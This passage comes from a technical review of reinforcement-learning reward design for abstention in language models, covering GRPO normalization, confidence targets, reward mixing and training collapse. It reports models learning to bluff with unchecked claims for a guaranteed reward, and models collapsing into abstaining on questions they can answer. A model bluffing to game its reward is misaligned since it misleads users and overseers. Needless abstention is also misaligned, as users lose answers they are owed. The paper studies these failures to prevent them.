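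The test shows that the formulas hold for a realistic mix of easy and hard questions, not just for one value of q. It is weaker evidence about full training runs, because the language model's weights never changed, so its answers couldn't improve and updates on one question couldn't alter what it knew about another. When Che and colleagues trained whole models, they used a leave-one-out baseline and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Their analysis also leaves out ratio clipping and length normalization.

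### The threshold when questions differ in difficulty

Bottman and Oblomkov reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Their experiments, including the one on grade-school math described earlier, used only mean-centering. In an appendix, they calculate what dividing by the standard deviation would have done on their main task, where a model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules.

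When a statement doesn't follow, the model can claim that it does, which isn't checked and always earns a reward of b. Or it can say that the statement doesn't follow and list everything that does, which earns r if a checker accepts the list and 0 otherwise. The first option corresponds to abstaining, because its reward is certain, and the second corresponds to answering. If the checker accepts a share p of the lists, the second option earns more on average when pr/b is above 1.

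They sampled 16 responses from their starting model on each of 1,000 such problems and calculated the expected push for groups of eight. Attempts had an average success rate of 0.77. With mean-centering, the push changed direction at pr/b = 0.97, close to the simple prediction of 1. With division by the standard deviation, it changed direction at r = b, which corresponds to pr/b = 0.77. The result was the same when they set the share of unchecked claims to 10%, 30% or 50%.

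Groups where every attempt succeeds explain this. When r is just above b, the rewards in such a group differ only by r − b. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns this small difference into a full-sized push toward attempting, which outweighs the effect of groups with failed attempts.

Adding λ to every reward in the three-way scheme gives b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer, so r is larger than b for every finite λ. By the same calculation, if a set of questions had these success rates and the model abstained at one of the tested rates, no penalty would make the average push favor abstaining. This is consistent with the limit of 0.78 above, because a set with an average success rate of 0.77 contains many questions that the model nearly always gets right.

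Bottman and Oblomkov also point out that the threshold under the division depends on how success rates vary between questions, so two training sets with the same average success rate can have different thresholds. A developer therefore can't use a simple conversion table to find a larger λ that corrects for the shift. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model with the division, so this prediction is also untested.

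### Why λ = 1 is safe

At λ = 1, the reward for a right answer is as far above the reward for abstaining as the reward for a wrong answer is below it. Swapping the right and wrong answers in a group therefore reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. At q = 0.5, the original group and the swapped group are equally likely, so their effects on training cancel. The threshold is therefore exactly 0.5 for any group size and answer rate.

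Right-or-wrong grading is safe in a different sense, since its threshold is zero with or without the division.

Che and colleagues use the λ = 1 case to explain why TruthRL reduced hallucinations without running into this problem. TruthRL already used a penalty of 1, so an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing. TruthRL's success is therefore not evidence that the same method would work at λ = 4 or λ = 9.

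### The case for normalization

Some questions produce much larger updates than others, so a single step size may be too large for some and too small for the rest. Dividing by each question's standard deviation adjusts the step size for that question.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, develop this into a proof for right-or-wrong rewards. They show that the variance of a question's rewards limits how sharply its gradient can change as the parameters move. A smaller step is safer when the variance is high, because the gradient can change quickly, and a larger step is possible when the variance is low. GRPO makes this adjustment automatically when it divides by the standard deviation.

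Under their assumptions, the convergence bound for GRPO equals the bound for plain REINFORCE multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over questions and training steps, so it is better when that average is below 0.4. If the model got every question right half the time, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the factor 1.25, so the division would make the bound worse. At a success rate of 90%, they would be 0.3 and 0.75. Ge and colleagues measured factors below 1 in real training runs.

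The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct response and that updates on different questions don't interfere with each other. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the math sets GSM8K and MATH, dividing by the group's standard deviation beat both plain centering and dividing by a single standard deviation for all questions. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when variance differed most between questions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

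This result doesn't conflict with the cancellation of λ, because Ge and colleagues divide by the question's true standard deviation, which doesn't depend on which responses are in the group. Dividing by it changes the size of the update on a question but not its expected direction, even with a three-way reward. The threshold shifts only because GRPO estimates the standard deviation from the same few responses whose advantages it scales.

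A developer could therefore keep much of the adjustment without losing λ, for instance by estimating each question's standard deviation from earlier samples. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as in REINFORCE++, should also preserve the threshold almost exactly, since a single group has little effect on that standard deviation, but it no longer adjusts for individual questions.

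### Dr. GRPO and current practice

Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in 2025, in a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They objected that the division makes a question's weight depend on its difficulty, a concern unrelated to abstention (recounted in Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO, which divides by it, and to the square of the standard deviation under Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. A question solved once in eight attempts gets 44% as much weight as one solved four times in eight under Dr. GRPO, and 66% as much under GRPO. Dividing raises the relative weight of very easy questions in the same way.

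*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a change of objective. With large groups, mean-centering alone maximizes the success rate q, while GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√q), which rises fastest when q is near 0 or 1.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the developer's goal. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. For Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the most extreme prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division is a choice about which prompts to emphasize in training. With a three-way reward and λ other than 1, it also changes which answers training encourages,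 which is a much stronger reason to drop it.

Some current pipelines divide by the standard deviation and others do not. Bottman and Oblomkov write that many implementations divide by default, though they turned the division off in their own runs with verl, a widely used training library. They also cite RLEC, a method that trains models toward explicit confidence targets and omits the division because of the cancellation in groups with two reward values. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) keeps the division when training five models on math problems in groups of 16 with the TRL library. Its rewards depend only on correctness, so there is no λ for the division to cancel.

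Removing the division also changes the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for right-or-wrong rewards, removing it can shrink advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of eight and by up to a factor of 10 in groups of 64 to 128. With a large penalty, removing it can instead increase them. In the group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions at λ = 9, the wrong answer's advantage becomes three times as large. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in step size could be mistaken for an effect of the threshold.

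## The size of the penalty and the adding of several rewards

A developer can add a constant to every reward, multiply every reward by the same positive number, or change one reward relative to the other two. Only the last changes the answering threshold. The table starts from λ = 9.

| Rewards | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Equivalent λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0.90 |
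| Add 9 to everything | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Multiply everything by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Pay 0.5 for abstaining | 1 | 0.5 | −9 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Cut the penalty to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Adding a constant to every reward shifts the group mean by the same amount, so the second row trains exactly like the first. Multiplying by 0.1 makes every mean-centered advantage ten times smaller. This acts like a smaller learning rate, and it weakens the reward relative to any penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, which undoes much of the learning-rate effect.

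Chen and Li (2026) show in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that a reward of ρ for abstaining raises the confidence threshold for answering from λ/(1 + λ) to (λ + ρ)/(1 + λ). The same reward therefore raises the threshold less when the penalty λ is larger. A reward of 0.1 raises it by ten percentage points under right-or-wrong grading (λ = 0), but by only one point at λ = 9.

Chen and Li also point out that responses cut off at the length limit must be assigned a reward. If they receive 0, as abstentions do, the reward gives the model no incentive to say "I don't know" rather than run out of tokens. Their models trained with a penalty for wrong answers did run out of tokens more often.

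Changing the ratio works in practice. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard math problems at different values of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of responses and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

Training a separate model for every λ takes a lot of compute, and users differ in how much an error harms them. A single model could instead take the required reliability, p, from its prompt. A penalty of λ = p/(1 − p) then puts the answering threshold exactly at p. For example, a target of 0.99 gives λ = 99.

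Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, calling it Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a target at random between 0 and 1. In the prompt, they told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded the target, and they listed the points for each outcome. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition.

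The model learned to abstain, but its abstention and error rates hardly depended on the target. It abstained too often even at p = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at p = 1. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many targets at once, and turned to methods in which the model states its confidence.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with λ in the prompt. Its behavior changed with λ in the right direction, but only weakly. They suspected that one model lacks the capacity to adapt to every penalty.

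### Why the target had no effect

He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a model with 4 billion parameters can learn the task. They attribute the earlier failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When a group has only two different rewards, this division cancels λ and therefore the target.

When He and colleagues repeated Explicit Risk Thresholding, groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually, most groups had identical rewards, and most of the others had only two different rewards. Groups with two rewards could still train the model to abstain, but they gave it little incentive to abstain more at one target than at another.

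The RLEC method subtracts the group's mean and leaves out the division. This restores the effect of the target, but the penalty p/(1 − p) has no upper limit. Without the division, questions with high targets can dominate the updates, and the size of the updates can swing from batch to batch.

RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, where the developer chooses b. A correct answer then earns (1 − p)^b, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −p(1 − p)^(b−1).

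| b | Correct / wrong at p = 0.1 | Correct / wrong at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / −0.11 | 1 / −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.32 / −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.9 / −0.1 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

The ratio of penalty to prize stays the same in each column, so the threshold does too. The average reward for answering is (1 − p)^(b−1) · (q − p), which is positive exactly when q is above p. Changing b changes how much each target counts in training. At b = 0, the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer is nine times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1, while at b = 1 the gap is the same for both targets.

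A small b gives a strong signal for telling targets apart, but training is steadier when b is large. RLEC raises b linearly from 0 to 1 over training.

### Clipping the reward

Reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, also bounds the penalty. Unlike multiplication, it changes the ratio of the penalty to the reward for a correct answer. If the lowest allowed reward is −5, the threshold can't exceed 5/6, so targets of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.99 all produce the same penalty. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 reduces any λ above 1 to 1, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 removes the penalty.

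Rescaling before the clip avoids this. Wu and colleagues also give a version of their reward that is 1 for a correct answer, 2p − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This version multiplies the original reward by 2(1 − p) and then adds 2p − 1, so it stays between −1 and 1 and keeps the threshold at p. After mean-centering, it is the same as RLEC's reward at b = 1, apart from a factor of two.

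### How well RLEC follows the target

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 questions. Half were math problems, and the other half came from a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions with background paragraphs, that sometimes leaves out the paragraphs needed for the answer. Each group had eight responses. The targets ranged from 0 to 0.9, and the prompt stated the target but not the points.

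The tests covered eight benchmarks in math, factual knowledge and science. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, with Explicit Risk Thresholding or with TruthRL's fixed λ = 1 barely responded to the target.

The model responds to the target but does not always meet it, since 81% is well short of 90%. The largest gaps are on obscure factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 4B model's accuracy fell short of the target by 0.381 on average, compared with 0.389 after right-or-wrong training. If its accuracy was similar at every target, it was only about 8%. RLEC made the model abstain on more of these questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

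The model did much better on competition math. He and colleagues tested targets 0.01 apart on two years of AIME problems, with 1,024 samples at each target. The abstention rate rose steadily with the target, even between 0.9 and 0.95, a range not used in training. At low targets, the model dropped many wrong answers while losing almost no correct ones.

### Which change made the difference

The strongest evidence about the division is that restoring it, with the rest of RLEC unchanged, made the abstention curves for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 nearly coincide. Doubling the group size to 16 in Explicit Risk Thresholding didn't separate the curves either, although it roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses. On the math problems, more groups then contained all three outcomes, but the curves still largely overlapped.

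Leaving out the division cost little accuracy. With right-or-wrong rewards, the 4B model scored 58.2% without it and 58.5% with it.

The unlimited penalty seems to be a smaller problem. With b fixed at 0, the model separated the targets early in training, though its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. However, these runs never used a penalty above 9, whereas Wu and colleagues drew targets from the whole range, so about one question in a hundred had a penalty above 99.

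With b fixed at 0.5, the targets separated only after about 400 steps, and with b fixed at 1 they never clearly separated. All these rewards have the same threshold, so the threshold alone isn't enough to predict what a model learns in a limited run. At b = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer at p = 0.9 is only 0.9 instead of 9, so the incentive to abstain is much weaker.

The evidence for gradually raising b is weak. Raising it gradually gave a forced-answer accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 57.0% for b = 0 and 57.2% for b = 0.5, but b = 0.5 came slightly closer to its targets than the gradual increase did. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

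### Following a target or stating a confidence

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to state a confidence with each answer. To apply a target to RLCR, they kept an answer if its stated confidence was at least p and otherwise counted it as an abstention. The results below pool all the test questions. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy missed the target. The score is the three-way reward multiplied by 1 − p, averaged over ten targets.

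| Model | Training | Forced-answer accuracy | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Right-or-wrong | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B | Right-or-wrong | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

At 4B, RLEC met its targets more closely than RLCR but earned a lower score. At 30B, it was better on both measures. Much of the 30B advantage comes from the two benchmarks of obscure facts, where RLCR kept answering too often. RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the other six benchmarks.

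The two 30B models also made about the same share of errors when they answered the same share of questions. RLEC therefore seems to help more with choosing how often to answer than with recognizing which answers are wrong. It also offers finer control, because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

### Adding rewards together

Many training runs combine several rewards, such as those for correctness, format and length, usually by adding them and then normalizing the total. Subtracting the group mean removes a format reward that every response earns equally, but a format reward that only some outcomes can earn shifts the confidence threshold above which answering earns more than saying "I don't know".

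Suppose a response earns 0.2 for putting its final answer in a box, and an abstention never has a box. At λ = 1, the rewards become 1.2 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −0.8 for a wrong answer. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the developer only meant to reward formatting.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny reward very influential. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for its style. After the division, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. Without the division, it would get less than 0.01.

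*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this effect in models trained to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. The models earned a small extra reward for how well they predicted their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, much of the remaining variation came from this extra reward, and the division scaled that variation up to full size.

The models became very good at predicting and almost stopped completing tasks. Their final success rate was 1% or lower whether the extra reward's coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to that of models trained without the extra reward. Wang's tasks didn't involve abstention, but the same arithmetic applies to a small bonus for abstaining or for accurate confidence.

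### An abstention bonus outside the reward

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO with λ = 1 and adds a bonus meant to reward abstention more on hard questions. The bonus for each abstention is 1 − 2s, where s is the share of the group's answers that are correct. It is 1 if all the answers are wrong, 0 if half are correct and −1 if all are correct.

TIAR adds the bonus after normalization. An earlier version included it in the reward, which on hard questions raised the group's mean and lowered the advantage of the few correct answers. The table compares the two methods for a group with one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions, using a bonus of 0.6.

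| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
| Bonus inside the reward | +1.34 | −0.99 | +0.87 |
| Bonus after normalization (TIAR) | +1.98 | −0.90 | +1.14 |

Pan and colleagues tested the first version on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets with many questions a model should decline to answer. Compared with no bonus, putting the bonus inside the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points and raised abstention F1 by 0.15 points. Abstention F1 combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of questions it should have declined that it did decline.

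Dividing by the standard deviation probably does more lasting harm than subtracting the higher mean, since the effect of a baseline largely cancels on average. In the example, the bonus raises the standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.86, which shrinks the normalized gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 2.87 to 2.33. Adding the bonus after the division avoids this.

TIAR also leaves the answering threshold at 0.5. Its bonus changes sign at the same success rate as the original incentive, so it strengthens the incentive to answer above that rate and the incentive to abstain below it.

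The measured gains are small. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the version without a bonus on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%.

Pan and colleagues trained each version once, for 20 steps, on 656 questions. They also tried weaker bonuses. At half strength the results were similar, but at 0.3 of full strength, accuracy on one dataset of current-affairs questions was 37%, compared with 54% with no bonus. It is hard to see why a weak bonus would do more harm than a strong one or none. Chance differences between runs are a simpler explanation, and they could easily be larger than TIAR's gains.

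### Normalizing each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a more general solution. Their method normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the weighted results. It then normalizes the totals over the whole batch to keep the update size stable.

The GDPO paper gives an example with two responses and two rewards, in which one response earns neither reward. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO assigns advantages twice as large when that response earns both.

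Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses averaged 76% with GRPO and 81% with GDPO.

GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the right format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. Dropping the division preserves λ but can leave a small second reward with too little influence.

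Under GDPO, the size of a reward doesn't matter, because normalization removes any constant factor. A calibration bonus multiplied by 0.01 has the same effect as one multiplied by 1. Only a weight applied after normalization changes a reward's influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a setting for this weight in TRL, a widely used training library. With a weight of 0.1, a calibration term stays small relative to correctness, even in the all-wrong groups that caused trouble in Wang's runs.

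*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applies the same idea to calibration. It computes one normalized advantage for whether the answer is correct and another for how closely the stated confidence matches a target based on the group's accuracy.

GDPO could also let a developer keep the division without losing λ. Suppose the developer splits the three-way reward into a prize for correct answers and a penalty for wrong ones, then normalizes each separately. If the two have equal weights, the threshold is 0.5 whatever the original penalty was. The table shows the thresholds for groups of eight when the penalty has a weight of 9.

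| How often the model answers | GRPO at λ = 9 | GDPO, penalty weight 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Far less than 1 time in 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Nearly always | 0.74 | 0.90 |

In much larger groups, GDPO's threshold can rise to almost 0.99 when the model answers only occasionally. These figures follow from the formula. Liu and colleagues did not train models to abstain, so it is unknown how well this works in practice.

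Separate normalization doesn't always help. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes GDPO as an idea that failed.

Changing a reward's weight also has less effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In math training, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to keep responses short, which at first lowered their accuracy. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

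Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A reward for abstaining is even easier to earn, since one short sentence is enough on any question. A developer can't make this reward depend on whether the response itself is correct, but can make it depend on the other responses in the group, as TIAR does.

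## Why some runs end in always abstaining or always guessing

A model has collapsed when it abstains on nearly every question, or answers nearly every question, whatever its chance of being right. Collapse into abstaining usually starts early in training, when the model is still wrong so often that answering brings less reward on average than abstaining. Collapse into guessing starts when answering brings more reward on average, even though many of the questions are too hard for the model. In both cases, the model soon stops trying the other option, so training can no longer compare the rewards for the two.

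### How the signal fades

Under mean-centering, the expected push toward answering is h(1 − h) times the average reward for answering. This push nearly vanishes when the model almost always answers or almost always abstains, an effect known as saturation.

| Answer rate (h) | h(1 − h) | Groups of eight with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |

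On a question with q = 0.95 at λ = 1, answering earns 0.9 points on average. A model that answers with probability h = 0.5 gets an expected push of 0.225 toward answering. At h = 0.0001, the push is 2,500 times weaker, and only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains an answer. If the model followed the expected push exactly, returning to h = 0.5 would take about 90 times as many updates from h = 0.0001 as from h = 0.01. A KL penalty doesn't reliably help, because its pull toward the starting model also weakens as h approaches 0.

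Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. When one outcome has nearly all the probability, the gradient of the expected reward is at most proportional to the probability of the other outcomes. The bound applies whether that outcome is abstaining or answering wrongly, so a model that is nearly always wrong also learns slowly.

Saturation weakens the push from training but never reverses it, so it explains why a model stays collapsed but not how it collapsed. If a model could learn each question separately, training would keep pushing it, however weakly, to answer every question with q above the threshold. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up following Chow's rule, provided any KL penalty is weak.

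### How hard questions silence easy ones

In real models, an update that makes "I don't know" more likely on a hard question also makes it more likely on easy ones. In the extreme case, where every update changes the model's tendency to abstain by the same amount on all questions, only the average reward for answering matters.

Suppose half the training questions have q = 0.9 and the other half q = 0.1, with λ = 2. Answering earns 0.7 points on an easy question and loses 1.7 on a hard one, for an average of −0.5. Training then pushes the model to abstain on every question, including the easy ones.

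Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the whole model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model's first token determined whether it answered, so they could read off h exactly. In all three runs, the median answer rate on 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. The model still knew the answers, since it got 94% to 97% of these questions right throughout training when forced to respond.

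A control experiment set the advantages on the hard questions to zero and kept everything else the same. The median answer rate on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse, though the mixture was designed to produce a collapse.

A model can stay stuck for thousands of updates before recovering. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the median answer rate on easy questions collapsed within ten updates, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, and then recovered to 1.0 before update 7,900. The smaller model did not recover in 8,000 updates.

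### A maze with an easy way out

Collapse can also happen outside language models. Arora and colleagues built a maze task in which a small neural network can try to reach a goal for a reward of 1, or take a passage that is always clear to a safe square for a reward of c. Hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. Going to the safe square corresponds to abstaining, so the answering threshold is c and λ = c/(1 − c).

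With c = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO went to the safe square 100% of the time after a few updates. Other values of c gave the following results with RLOO:

| Safe reward (c) | Equivalent λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | Almost never uses the safe square, makes many errors |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Solves some mazes, then stops improving |
| 0.3 or more | 0.43 or more | Always goes to the safe square |

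Only a narrow range of rewards produced a useful mixture of trying for the goal and choosing the safe square. The network initially reached the goal about 20% of the time, so at c = 0.3 and above the safe square probably did give more reward on average at first, and training followed that incentive. But the goal was reachable in every maze, and a network that kept trying could have improved enough for the goal to give more reward than the safe square.

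An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, did not prevent the collapse at any strength Arora and colleagues tried. GRPO always ended at the safe square, and so did RLOO, except with the largest bonus, where it ended in constant errors.

### Predicting collapse before training

Bottman and Oblomkov propose a rule that a developer can check before training. Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that are right. They expect the model to keep answering if λ is below q/(1 − q) and to collapse into abstaining if λ is above it. This is Chow's rule applied to the average question, because λ is below q/(1 − q) exactly when q is above the answering threshold.

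The seven tests of the rule all used mean-centering and groups of eight. Only one involved abstention. In the other six, the sure payoff came from a bluff, a claim that earns a fixed reward because nothing checks it. Four of these used the logic task described earlier, where the model could falsely claim that a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. The other two used Python functions. The model could call a function correct, which always earned the fixed reward, or call it buggy and give an input, which earned a reward only if the function failed on that input.

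In these six conditions, attempting a checkable response corresponds to answering. A run survives if the model still makes the honest choice on at least 60% of the problems where bluffing is possible, and collapses if it makes that choice on at most 20%. The table gives the ratio of q to the threshold on each side of the switch.

| Condition | Starting q | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
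|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, grade-school math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, and the rule needed no fitted constants. However, many of the ranges are wide, and most of their endpoints come from just one run each. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the rule works for larger models.

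The extra training raised q from 0.66 to 0.77 on the longer proofs, while the later reward stayed the same. With that reward, all three runs from the original model ended in always abstaining or always guessing, but none of the three runs from the improved model did.

The two grade-school math runs that collapsed used a penalty of λ = 9.4, at which answering earns more reward than abstaining only when accuracy is above 0.90. Their accuracy when answering rose, but only to 0.80 and 0.77. One run had stopped answering by step 50 and the other by step 80.

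### When honest runs dip first

The ranges for the code models are wide because runs with a ratio of 1.25 fell almost to zero before they began to recover. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B called 66% of the buggy functions buggy at the start, 0% by step 30, and only 39% at step 100, when training ended.

Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the dip to the correct functions. Training rightly pushes the model to say "correct" on those, and the push carries over to buggy functions. They measured this carry-over from the gradients of four starting models. A push from one kind of problem moved the model's choice on the other kind 0.89 to 1.03 times as much as a push from the same kind, so early in training the model's choices on all the problems move almost together. The dip ends once the model reliably calls correct functions correct, because the groups for those functions then contain only one choice and no longer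 push the model.

Training the model on buggy functions alone removed the dip, and after ten steps the model called 92% of them buggy. By step 30, though, it also called every correct function buggy.

Unanswerable questions should have a similar effect in abstention training. They would push the model to abstain on answerable questions too, but training without them would remove the pressure to abstain when no answer exists. Bottman and Oblomkov's math problems all had answers, so their abstention runs don't test this.

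### A race between skill and abstention

The rule uses the model's starting success rate, but that rate changes during training. If λ is slightly too high at the start, the model begins to abstain more and answer less, but the answers it still gives train it to be right more often. If q passes the threshold while the model still answers fairly often, answering starts to yield more reward than abstaining and the model recovers. If the model stops answering before then, it has no answers to learn from and keeps abstaining.

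To test whether rising skill is what saves these runs, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the normal reward with one that pays at random. In the random version, an attempt earns its reward with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not it is right. Both versions have the same average payoff at first, but only the normal one rewards improvement. These are the results on the logic task with shorter proofs:

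| Starting ratio | Normal reward: runs that survived | Random reward: runs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four runs with the normal reward first fell sharply, to lows between 6% and 48%, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. With the random reward, all four runs ended with honesty at 1% or below.

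The success rate could also have risen because the models gave up on harder problems and attempted only easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this by measuring how well the starting model did on the same problems. Of a 12-point rise, about 11 points came from improvement and 1 from easier problems.

Skill can help a run survive only if λ is just past the limit. On the longer proofs, the predicted chance of each run surviving at a ratio of 0.92 was at most 13%, and none of three runs did so within 160 steps. They ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the runs with random rewards ended near zero.

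The math run at λ = 2.93, with a starting ratio of 0.94, seems to be a similar case, since its accuracy rose past the threshold during training. Selective abstention could have raised its accuracy without improving the model's skill, but accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in a run at λ = 0.59, where the model almost never abstained. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the random reward with abstention, so the evidence that rising skill saved this run is less direct.

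A model that still abstains after training has also not necessarily learned when to abstain. At λ = 2.93, the trained model abstained more on hard problems but still answered most of them. It abstained on 11% of the held-out problems that it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

### Starting lenient and tightening later

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend that a developer who wants a harsh penalty start with a milder λ, below the starting model's q/(1 − q), and switch to the harsher λ once the model has improved enough for its q/(1 − q) to exceed it. For example, a model that improves from q = 0.70 to q = 0.79 could move from λ = 2 to λ = 3.5. λ = 9 would still be too harsh, because it requires q above 0.90.

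On the longer proofs, training began with 200 steps that rewarded only checked responses, which raised q from 0.66 to 0.77. Training then switched to the reward with a ratio of 0.92 for the original model. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and finished between 78% and 82%. Models trained on that second reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partially recovering.

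With shorter proofs, 100 lenient steps raised q from 0.77 to 0.87, and the model then stayed at least 89% honest under the harsher reward. When the lenient phase gave rewards at random, q didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the switch before recovering to 83%. The lenient phase therefore seems to work best when it also improves the model's skill.

Nobody has tested this schedule with abstention, but it fits a pattern other researchers have noticed. KARL, for instance, has an exploration stage before it calibrates abstention, because a fixed three-way reward made its models abstain too much early on. Bottman and Oblomkov add a measurable condition for when to switch.

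The schedule doesn't make the model distinguish between questions. Even if q averages 0.79, it may be far below the threshold on many questions, and the model still has to learn which ones.

### An objective that keeps its gradient

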